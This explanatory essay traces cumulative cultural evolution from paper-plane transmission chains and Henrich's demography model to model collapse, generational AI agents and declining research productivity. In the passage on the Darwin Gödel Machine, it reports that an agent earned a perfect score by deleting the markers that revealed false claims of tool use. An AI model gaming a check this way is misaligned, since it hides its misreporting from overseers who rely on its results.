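Psychologists can observe improvements accumulating across generations by replacing the members of a small group one at a time, so that each newcomer stands for a new generation. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, did this with ten chains of ten people. Each person tried to make a paper plane that would fly as far as possible. Newcomers watched earlier builders for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. The planes stayed on display with the distances they had flown. The average distance rose from 2.27 metres for the first builders to 7.15 metres for the tenth. Chains that built towers from dry spaghetti and modelling clay improved less, from 33.5 to 53.3 centimetres.

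Planes within a chain resembled one another more than they resembled planes from other chains, so people were copying their predecessors. Designs from different chains also became more alike over time, probably because some designs fly better and every chain was moving towards them.

*Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution* (Caldwell and Millen, 2009) reports a later experiment with 700 people, in which some newcomers could watch others build paper planes, some could see only the finished planes, and some could be taught. Each of these was enough for the planes to improve. But a folded sheet of paper shows how it was made, whereas manioc flour doesn't show that the cook waited two days. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* argues that people can work out how to make simple objects from the finished product, but that this becomes implausible as the method gets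 harder to see.

Later work made the plane experiments look less impressive. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, ran chains for eight generations with 543 people. They also had individuals build eight planes in a row alone, a comparison that most such experiments lack.

| What each builder could learn from | Change in flight distance from first to eighth plane or generation |
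|---|---|
| Only their own earlier planes | +1.38 m |
| One earlier builder's plane | +1.21 m |
| Two earlier builders' planes | +0.22 m |
| Four earlier builders' planes | −0.23 m |

The changes in the last two rows were too small to distinguish from zero. People working alone improved about as much as the best chains, so the paper-plane results show that a group can preserve what it learns, but not that it can improve more than one persistent person. Fay and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because each person working alone built eight planes and each chain member built only one.

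More surprisingly, having more planes to copy from did not help. Fay and colleagues suggest that people who had to look at four planes could not remember them all and copied each less accurately. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment on tying complicated knots that found the opposite, with chains doing markedly better when each learner could watch five people instead of one. Fay and colleagues point out that learners in that experiment could see everyone's scores and concentrate on the best performer. Extra teachers seem to help only when learners can tell which one to copy.

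In the experiment most relevant to Henrich's account, which Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2019, French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour, against a possible maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students in the chains scored 4.60 on average and the last scored 4.47, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

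In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. This did not make the wheels improve any faster. A fast wheel needs its weights close to the axle, and also arranged off-centre so that it starts quickly. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both points. Students whose inherited theory covered only one point mostly built wheels that fitted it. They ended up understanding that point better, and the other worse, than students who had inherited no theory.

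These results don't show that understanding is useless. The students had some sense of the physics and seldom tried hopeless arrangements. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another study using the same kind of experiment found that understanding did speed up improvement. The wheel also has only two properties that matter, so five people can get close to the best design by small adjustments, a method that could hardly have produced a working nuclear reactor.

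The harm done by half-right theories matters more for AI, because a language model learns an enormous number of explanations along with the facts. Some of those explanations will have the same narrowing effect.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how a population can lose its skills. In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. Learners vary by an amount β, and a few get lucky or have a good idea and surpass the person they copied.

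Henrich assumed that learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. In a group of N people, the best is then expected to be β ln N above the average. A typical copy of that person is lower by α. The average copy is 0.577β better than the typical one, because of the few learners in the long tail. Adding these together gives the change in average skill over one generation:

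change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N).

Average skill stays the same when the population size N equals e^(α/β − 0.577). This is about 616 people if α is 7 times β, and about 4,550 if α is 9 times β. A smaller population gradually loses the skill, even if everyone copies the best person available. With a ratio of 7, only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the teacher, which is why small groups struggle to maintain the skill.

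Each additional person helps less as the population grows. With the same ratio, a group of 100 loses 1.8β per generation, a group of 10,000 gains 2.8β, and a group of a million gains 7.4β. The largest group is 100 times the size of the second but improves less than three times as fast.

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that the result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the distribution of skill has a long tail. In Henrich's model, the best of a million people is twice as far above average as the best of a thousand. If skill followed a bell curve, the best of a million would be about one and a half times as far above average. The second assumption is that everyone finds and copies the most skilled person. If people copied someone at random, the term ln N would disappear, and with a ratio of 7, average skill would fall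 by 6.4β per generation whatever the population size.

### Did Tasmania lose its technology?

Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, its people then lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs. He attributes these losses to the drop in the number of people who could learn from one another.

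Others doubt that the loss happened on this scale. According to a review of the archaeological record cited by Fay and colleagues, Tasmanians did stop making simple bone tools but still made stone tools, clothes and canoes, some of which are more complex. People can also give up a tool because they no longer need it. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports that the anthropologist Dwight Read has pointed to small populations that maintain very complex technologies, and that Henrich has published a reply.

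Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. It also notes that earlier tests had given conflicting results. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) shows that population matters much less in models linking it to cultural complexity if complexity is defined differently, and that the available evidence isn't enough to determine which definition is right.

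Archaeologists also can't measure α and β for a skill that nobody practises any more. Estimates put Tasmania's population at a few thousand when Europeans arrived, so the model predicts improvement if α/β is 7 and may predict decline if it is 9. The model shows how isolation could cause a loss of skills, but its thresholds of 616 and 4,550 people are only illustrations. A more dependable lesson is that accurate copying can make up for a small population, which is relevant to machines because they can copy files perfectly.

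### Whether language models have a culture

Some people think AI systems can accumulate knowledge across generations without first having to develop a way to do it, as humans did. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeated an argument of Quintin Pope's to Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Patel said people had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but did not start farming until about 10,000 years ago, because they first had to build up a way of accumulating knowledge. Each new language model, he said, can simply train on the same text as the last model, or on that model's outputs.

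Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thinks language models have no real culture of their own. A new model inherits what people wrote, but models have not built up a growing body of knowledge for their own purposes. He suggested that they could share a giant scratchpad and edit it as they read and work, and that a model could write a book for other models. He also wanted something like AlphaGo's games against itself, with one model inventing harder and harder problems for another to solve. He thought this had not happened because the models were still like gifted children, with excellent memories but little grasp of what they were doing.

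Karpathy said this in 2025, and coding agents now commonly keep files of notes that later sessions can read, a small version of his scratchpad. But these notes usually record how one project works, and a model working for someone else never sees them.

Richard Sutton's more basic objection is that learning from people is the wrong place to start. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, without examples of the right action. Patel answered with one of Henrich's cases, seal hunting in the Arctic. It takes many steps, including making the bait, finding the seal, and preparing the meat safely. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders before they can improve anything. Sutton agreed but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". In his view, anyone who understood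 a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek compared two ways of training a model with 32 billion parameters. One version, trained only by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, solved 47.0 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. Another, trained to imitate 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, solved 72.6 percent. Imitation worked far better than trial and error here, but the imitating model still solved fewer problems than R1, which solved 79.8 percent.

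AlphaGo Zero had the opposite result, overtaking a network trained on human games within a day. The difference is probably in how easy it is to make a useful attempt. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn from each one, because there was always a winner. A small model that fails nearly every hard problem learns little from trying them, and an Arctic hunter may get only a few chances in a winter. Sutton's approach suits problems where trials are easy to run and informative, whereas Patel's suits most of what people had to learn during their history.

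Sutton told Patel that each child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a machine could learn once and pass its whole network to the next one as a starting point. He thought this would be a huge saving and much more important than learning from people.

In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces α to zero, so there is no minimum population. But if all the copies are identical, β is also zero, and no copy surpasses the teacher. Improvement would have to come from what the copies learn afterwards, and combining what they learn is much harder than copying a file. Sutton noted that training a network on something new often destroys what it knew before. He also warned that a system that absorbs knowledge from its copies could absorb something like a virus, which might change its goals or destroy it.

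### Training a model on its predecessor's results

The simplest way for AI systems to pass on what they learn would be to train each model on its predecessor's results, as a commenter proposed to Byrnes. Developers would have to decide what to include. Another participant thought that training on everything a model's copies wrote would be like giving a schoolchild the laboratory notebooks of a million graduate students and expecting the child to become a great scientist. People turn notebooks into papers, papers into reviews, and reviews into textbooks, and the participant thought AI systems should do something similar.

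Byrnes had already considered a version of this, in which a model thinks for a while and its successor trains only on the finished work. He thought it might help a little, but that mistakes would still build up. He grants that a language model might be able to invent a concept as deep as Grothendieck's schemes, a foundation of modern geometry, if it had all the necessary ideas to hand. But he doubts that it could then spend months building on the concept while holding it only in working memory. Retraining would at least address that concern by putting the concept in the weights.

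A simple calculation shows when Byrnes's worry about mistakes is justified. Suppose that a model makes 5 new mistakes in every 100 claims, and that each mistake per 100 claims in its training data adds another 1.2 per 100 to its own output. Without any checks, the number of mistakes per 100 claims rises from 5 in the first generation to 11, 18, 27 and 37 in the next four. If checks catch half of the mistakes before the next model trains on them, the rate levels off at 12.5 per 100. With these figures, mistakes grow without limit only if the checks catch fewer than about one in six.

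So the checks can be quite poor and still prevent a collapse, but they have to catch the inherited mistakes. A model will struggle to do this alone because it learned those mistakes as facts, and other models may share them, as the studies of correlated errors suggest. Tests that don't depend on any model's opinion are much safer, such as checking a proof in Lean, running a program to see if it crashes, or taking a laboratory measurement. The proposal therefore looks strong in mathematics and programming, plausible in parts of biology, and weak in fields such as economics, where Byrnes thinks discernment matters most.

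### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output with no checks. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

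The main cause resembles the chance loss of skills in a small population. A model writes a limited amount of text, so it may leave out rare facts, which the next model then can't learn. Suppose a fact appears once in the text a model is trained on, and each model reproduces the frequencies it saw. The probability that the fact is missing from the next generation's text is about e⁻¹, or 37 percent, and the probability that it has vanished after ten generations is about 84 percent. A fact that appears a thousand times is very unlikely to vanish in that time, so the text loses rare facts before it becomes nonsense.

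Karpathy thinks even good models give a narrow range of answers without anyone noticing. Each answer looks reasonable, he told Patel, but together they cover only a tiny part of what one could say. He complained that ChatGPT had only about three jokes. He gave this narrowness as a reason why a model can't simply reflect on a book and train on its reflections, as people seem to do.

Model collapse depends heavily on throwing the old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two approaches, replacing the data in each generation and adding the new data to everything that came before. They solved both cases exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. When each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times what it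 was after the first. When the data accumulates, generation i contributes only 1/i of the total, so it adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first generation. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error never rises above about 1.64 times its starting value. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

Human societies keep their old records, which is why biologists could rediscover Mendel's work in 1900. A model trained on its own text can likewise keep its earlier training data, but this only limits the damage. The error never drops below its starting value, because the model's own text contains no new information about the world.

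### Generations of artificial agents

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), by Cook, Lu and colleagues, was an early attempt to produce a ratchet among AI agents. It used reinforcement learning to train agents on simple tasks, such as visiting places on a grid in the right order. Each generation could watch an agent from the previous one and also explore for itself. When training balanced the two, later generations did better than agents that had the same total amount of experience in a single lifetime. Chains of people making paper planes did not outperform lone learners in the same kind of comparison, but the agents' tasks were far simpler than anything in science.

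*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a game over ten generations, deciding how much to give to one another. After each generation, the more successful half survived and gave advice to newcomers, who then devised their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o, so passing on advice doesn't guarantee progress. The experiment can't show whether selection caused the changes, since a model might drift towards generosity whenever it rewrites a strategy. The 2026 study included a comparison without selection to separate these two explanations.

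*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that language-model agents invented a variety of new languages for talking to one another, and that some new agents learned languages they could not construct alone. The paper takes this as a sign that current models have what is needed for cultural accumulation. Learning something one could not have invented is an important part of that process, but the languages would also have to keep improving over many generations.

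Whether improvement continues seems to depend on the agents' surroundings. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they could make lasting objects for others to use and extend. In some populations, agents built on one another's creations and formed institutions with rules, while other populations collapsed or stopped developing. Agents kept building on earlier work when pressure from the environment, limits on their thinking, and shared objects reinforced one another. Without this combination, having more agents or smarter ones was not enough.

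The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, passes on the code of a software-writing agent. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new version on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it still works. The underlying language model never changes. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 percent. A variant that kept only the latest version did worse, because some mediocre agents turned out to be ancestors of very good ones.

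The system's tests could reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed the false claims. The researchers caught this by reading the archive, which recorded every change the agent's ancestors had made.

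## How fast human knowledge has grown

Experiments with artificial agents usually run for about ten generations, while people have been passing on knowledge for thousands of generations. How fast that knowledge has grown depends on the measure. According to *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), the world's total of scientific publications doubled about every 14 years after about 1950. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Income per person in the United States, which depends partly on useful knowledge, took about 35 years to double.

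Major discoveries may not have become more frequent. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked physicists at leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, and the physicists rated those of the 1910s to 1930s highest. In chemistry and medicine, scientists rated later discoveries slightly above earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science makes important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate while using far more people and money. Scientists may underrate recent work, though, because a discovery's consequences can take decades to appear.

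Estimates of growth also depend on whether one counts amounts or percentages. Doubling the 2,300 transistors on Intel's first processor, released in 1971, added 2,300, whereas doubling the number on a modern chip adds billions. Economists usually define an idea as something that improves performance by a fixed percentage, so both doublings count the same. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, but admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

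### The long slow period

According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology changed extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that people with modern anatomy have existed. Farming, draft animals, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years.

Nobody recorded the state of knowledge in the Stone Age, so economists estimate it from population. They assume that people who learned to produce more food had more surviving children, until income per person fell back to its previous level. Under this assumption, a larger population indicates better technology.

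Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with a second assumption, that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a million, so a larger population gets more inventions for everyone to share. If A is the level of technology, p the population and g the research productivity of one person, then

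growth rate of A = g × p.

Because land is limited, each extra worker adds less food than the last. Kremer represents this with a number α between 0 and 1, and finds that population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. Therefore

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α).

In Kremer's model, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling should take about half as long as the one before. His figures roughly fit this from the Middle Ages onwards. The world had 200 million people in the year 600, 425 million in 1500, 900 million in 1800, 1.8 billion in 1920 and 3.7 billion in 1970, so the doublings took about 900, 300, 120 and 50 years. Taken literally, the model predicts an infinite population at a definite date. Kremer says this won't happen because people have fewer children once they become rich enough. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a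 year in the 1960s.

Under the model, a given number of person-years should raise the population by the same percentage in any era. Kremer's population figures allow a rough check.

| Period | Person-years lived | Population multiplied by | Growth per 100 billion person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 590 billion | 4 | 27% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 200 billion | 43 | 550% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 425 billion | 3.2 | 32% |
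| 1600 to 1900 | 250 billion | 3.0 | 55% |
| 1900 to 1990 | 250 billion | 3.3 | 61% |

People lived more than twice as many person-years before farming as between 1900 and 1990, yet population, and by assumption technology, grew about as much in both periods. The Stone Age growth rate per person-year is therefore roughly half the modern one, which is surprisingly close for such different societies. This suggests that Stone Age progress was slow mainly because there were so few people. The exception is the period in which people took up farming. Farming raises population directly, so the figures for that period probably exaggerate how much else people learned. The last row probably understates progress, because population stopped following technology once people chose to have smaller families.

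Estimates of ancient population are also partly guesswork, and the available data sets are less independent than they look. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces the sources of the two main series on long-run world income. One uses Kremer's population estimates, and the other relies heavily on the same 1978 population atlas that Kremer used for years before 1500. Agreement between them is therefore weak confirmation of either.

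Kremer's other test compares regions instead of growth rates. The rising seas that cut off Tasmania also separated Australia, the Americas and the Old World (Africa, Europe and Asia) from one another. If population drives invention, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, when ships reconnected them. By Kremer's ranking, technology followed land area, with the Old World first, the Americas second, Australia third and Tasmania last. He calculates that this order had a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random.

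Four regions is a small sample, however, and the Old World had other advantages, including wheat, cattle and horses. Archaeologists also dispute how simple Tasmania's technology was. Kremer's estimates of Tasmania's population density range from 0.018 to 0.074 people per square kilometre, so the island may have been either more or less densely populated than mainland Australia, at 0.026.

### Why growth sped up after 1600

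Population doesn't explain where the recent acceleration began. Kremer puts China's population in 1600 at 160 million, many times England's, but the Industrial Revolution started in England. He accepts that institutions and income affect how much research people do.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the change to propositional knowledge (how nature works) and prescriptive knowledge (how to do things) beginning to reinforce each other. In the seventeenth century, theory often misled practical people. Aristotle's followers held that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but real pumps failed above about ten metres. By the middle of the eighteenth century, engineers such as John Smeaton were measuring the performance of model waterwheels. Traditional wheels captured perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy, and the improved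 ones 60 to 80 percent. The measurements also improved the theory of moving water.

Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested this on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged about 55 words and served as summaries. He adapted a language model to text of the period and used it to turn each title into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for titles with similar meanings. He measured how innovative a title was by dividing its similarity to titles from the next 20 years in its field by its similarity to earlier ones. He also measured how much each technical title drew on recent science, and each scientific title on recent technical work, compared with similar earlier titles in its own field.

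Before 1720, technical works that drew more on science were less innovative than other works in their field from the same year. The relationship became positive around 1740. For 1760 to 1779, a technical work that drew twice as much on science was about 10.6 percent more innovative. Drawing on practical knowledge made no difference to scientific works until 1740, but for 1760 to 1779, a scientific work that drew twice as much on it was 8.3 percent more innovative. As a check, Koschnick repeated the analysis with every other subject in the catalogue, including poetry, law and medicine. For 1760 to 1779, none had as large an association.

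This timing agrees with Mokyr's account, but the results don't prove that science caused the inventions. Koschnick's measure of innovation is also noisy, and its correlation with later citations of patents from 1720 to 1799 is only 0.02. He found no significant effect for textiles, even though spinning and weaving machines were central to the Industrial Revolution.

Other historians give more weight to economics. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so labour-saving machines were worth inventing there and not elsewhere. He and Mokyr could both be right, since Allen mainly explains why people wanted new machines and Mokyr explains why they kept finding ways to build better ones.

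### Counting papers

Science began to grow before the Industrial Revolution, and publications are the longest continuous record of that growth. Derek de Solla Price argued that the scientific literature grows exponentially, with the number of new papers each year a constant fraction of all earlier ones. He expected growth to slow eventually, because science can't absorb an ever larger share of people and money.

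Bornmann and colleagues measured the growth of the scientific literature using four databases, one of which goes back to 1665. They fitted growth curves to the cumulative number of publications in each year. Over the whole period the literature grew by 4.10 percent a year and doubled every 17.3 years. Exponential growth fitted the totals better than the levelling off that Price expected, and the fit improved further when they let the growth rate change at certain dates.

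| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| After 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The slow period after 1881 includes two depressions and two world wars. At the latest growth rate, half of all papers ever published are less than 14 years old.

The figures depend a good deal on the method. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the works that later papers cited and found growth of less than 1 percent a year until the mid-eighteenth century, 2 to 3 percent until the period between the world wars, and 8 to 9 percent after that. This method leaves out works that are no longer cited, so it probably exaggerates how fast the literature has grown.

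The number of papers could grow because each scientist publishes more or because there are more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for the growing number of co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that scientists did not publish more than their predecessors, and in most fields published less. The number of scientists must therefore have grown about as fast as the number of papers. So the count of papers is a fairly good measure of how much research people do, but a poor measure of how much they learn from it.

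### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues measured how much progress each researcher produces. They start from an identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

For the whole US economy, they measured growth by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research, software and similar products by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of people the money could have hired at that wage, so better researchers who are paid more count for more.

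Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, while productivity growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8. Research productivity, meaning productivity growth per effective researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year.

The clearest case Bloom and colleagues present is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014.

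Chip density grew 35 percent a year in both 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it was 18 times larger in 2014. With the 1971 effort as one unit, research productivity fell from 35 percent per unit to 1.9 percent. It fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. In 2014, a team the size of the industry's entire 1971 research staff would have needed about 36 years to double chip density, instead of the two years the industry took.

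Other ways of counting research spending give declines in research productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone the decline is 347-fold, but Intel was a new company in 1971 with 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so its decline is weak evidence about chip research as a whole. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, some of the fall comes from crowding rather than harder problems. But even if output grows only with the number of researchers raised to the power 3/4, the 18-fold increase in effort counts as about 9-fold, and research productivity falls by the same factor.

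The result looks very different in absolute terms. Chips in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, so engineers were adding about three million times as many each year. The number of researchers had grown 18-fold, so each one was adding about 165,000 times as many. Bloom and colleagues' percentages are the right measure for predicting economic growth, but "ideas are getting harder to find" much less obviously describes an industry whose engineers accomplish more each year.

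They found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and by a similar amount for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the companies they examined. The economist Clancy reviewed further evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and reached much the same view, with some exceptions. The writer Alexey Guzey points out that the detailed case studies cover only three narrow areas.

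Research productivity may also have fallen partly because effort grew so fast. Chip companies treated the two-year doubling as a target and hired whoever they needed to meet it. If they had hired fewer people, progress would have been slower, but the easier improvements would have lasted longer. The record can't show how productive researchers would have been at a different pace.

### Why each discovery may cost more

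Researchers probably find the easier ideas first. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) builds a growth model on this assumption, treating each piece of research as a random attempt to beat the best method so far. The chance that attempt number n beats all earlier ones is 1/n, so 1,000 attempts produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce about 14.4. To set records at a steady pace, researchers must therefore keep multiplying the number of attempts. If each record improves on the last by the same percentage on average, steady growth takes ever more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues found.

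Particle physics is an extreme example of discoveries becoming harder. J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897 with glass tubes on a laboratory bench. The discovery of the Higgs boson, announced in 2012, required a 27-kilometre ring of magnets and two teams of about 3,000 people each. But new tools and theories can also make discoveries easier, and may open fields where nobody has yet found the easy ideas. Combining existing ideas could have the same effect, since the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. Kortum's model leaves this out by assuming that researchers always draw from the same set of possibilities.

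The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another cause in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising and working in larger teams. Jones found signs of both in US patents, where inventors' age at first patent and the size of their teams had risen. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and famous inventors, he found that the average age at which they did their greatest work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

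Longer training alone explains only a small part of the decline. Starting six years later shortens a career that would have run from 25 to 65 by 15 percent. Specialisation may contribute more, because a team has to coordinate and may have no member who understands the whole problem, but its effect is harder to measure.

Because an AI model is trained once and then copied, the copies would avoid much of the burden of knowledge, but they would still face a shortage of easy ideas.

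### Whether papers have become less disruptive

*Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, takes a different approach, which relies on citations instead of researchers and output. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, treats a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it was built on. For each paper, they looked at the next five years and counted the later papers that cited it but none of its references (F), those that cited both (B), and those that cited only its references (R). The index is

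(F − B) / (F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. If F is 8, B is 2 and R is 10, the index is 0.3. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later biologists mostly didn't need to cite what came before it.

The average disruptiveness score for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010, and for the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. Patent scores also fell after 1980. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant, however. This suggests that science kept producing major breaks with the past while the number of papers extending existing work grew.

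Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues traced much of the decline to faulty data in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). If a database is missing a paper's reference list, B and R are both zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such records are common for older papers. If 40 percent of one year's papers were missing their references and the rest scored zero on average, that year's average would be 0.4, about as high as the scores for 1945. As the databases improved, these false scores became rarer and the average fell.

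Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still fell significantly when they excluded such papers, even in their critics' preferred data. Another problem is that authors now cite many more works than they used to, as Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024). A paper with 50 references is far more likely than a paper with 10 to share one with a later article, which lowers its score even if science hasn't changed. Disruptiveness may have declined somewhat, but the original figures don't reliably measure how much.

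### Harder to find, or harder to use?

Some economists accept Bloom and colleagues' figures for growth and research spending but reject their explanation. Growth depends on researchers producing ideas, companies turning them into products, and those products raising output. Dividing growth by the number of researchers can't show which of these steps has weakened.

Records linking US companies' patents to their staff and sales over more than four decades show that the number of patents per researcher has risen, while the relationship between patents and company growth has stayed fairly stable. The companies' output slowed for reasons unrelated to their patenting. This evidence suggests that growth has become harder to achieve but ideas have not become harder to find.

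Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. American courts and lawmakers made them easier to obtain and defend from the 1980s, and companies collect them to use against competitors in lawsuits. Patents per researcher could therefore rise even if useful ideas became rarer. The patent evidence is also hard to apply to the chip industry, where Bloom and colleagues measured transistors directly instead of relying on economic growth. The case that ideas are getting harder to find seems strongest within a single mature technology and weakest for the economy as a whole.

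Most of this evidence comes from the last century. Before that, people with modern anatomy lived through some 8,000 generations, most of them with nearly the same tools as their grandparents. They had the loop, but it added very little in a lifetime. Knowledge has grown fast since about 1600, but the number of researchers has also risen steeply for nearly all of that time, so it is impossible to tell from history how far a large but fixed group of researchers would get, such as the geniuses Byrnes imagines sealing in a data centre. The nearest cases are small isolated populations such as Tasmania's, which had no full-time researchers.

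## What the historical pace implies for many AI researchers

Economists have a formula for how the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers, and a century of American data is enough to estimate most of it. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who later co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published it in 1995:

new knowledge per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ.

L is the number of researchers. A is the stock of knowledge, which economists measure by how productive it makes workers and machines. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace.

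The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries. If λ is 0.5, doubling them increases discoveries by only 41 percent, because many of the added researchers find what others would have found anyway, as with Merton's multiples. The exponent φ (phi) is the knowledge-feedback parameter. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make the next one easier, for example by supplying better instruments. If φ is negative, they make the next one harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

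Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g = δ × L^λ / A^(1 − φ). Suppose that the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n and that φ is less than 1. Then g settles at the value where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λn and the bottom at (1 − φ)g, so

steady growth rate = λ × n / (1 − φ).

Long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If a country doubled its research staff once and then held it constant, discoveries would come faster for a while, but growth would gradually fall towards zero. Kremer's model of early history uses the same formula with λ and φ both equal to 1, which removes that decline.

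Growth data can't separate λ from φ, but they give the ratio (1 − φ)/λ, which equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, and they estimated the ratio at 3.4 in their 2017 working paper. The 2020 published version implies about 3.1, based on the figure quoted from it in Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). With a ratio of 3.1, a country whose productivity has doubled needs 8.6 times as many researchers (2^3.1) to keep productivity growing at the same percentage rate.

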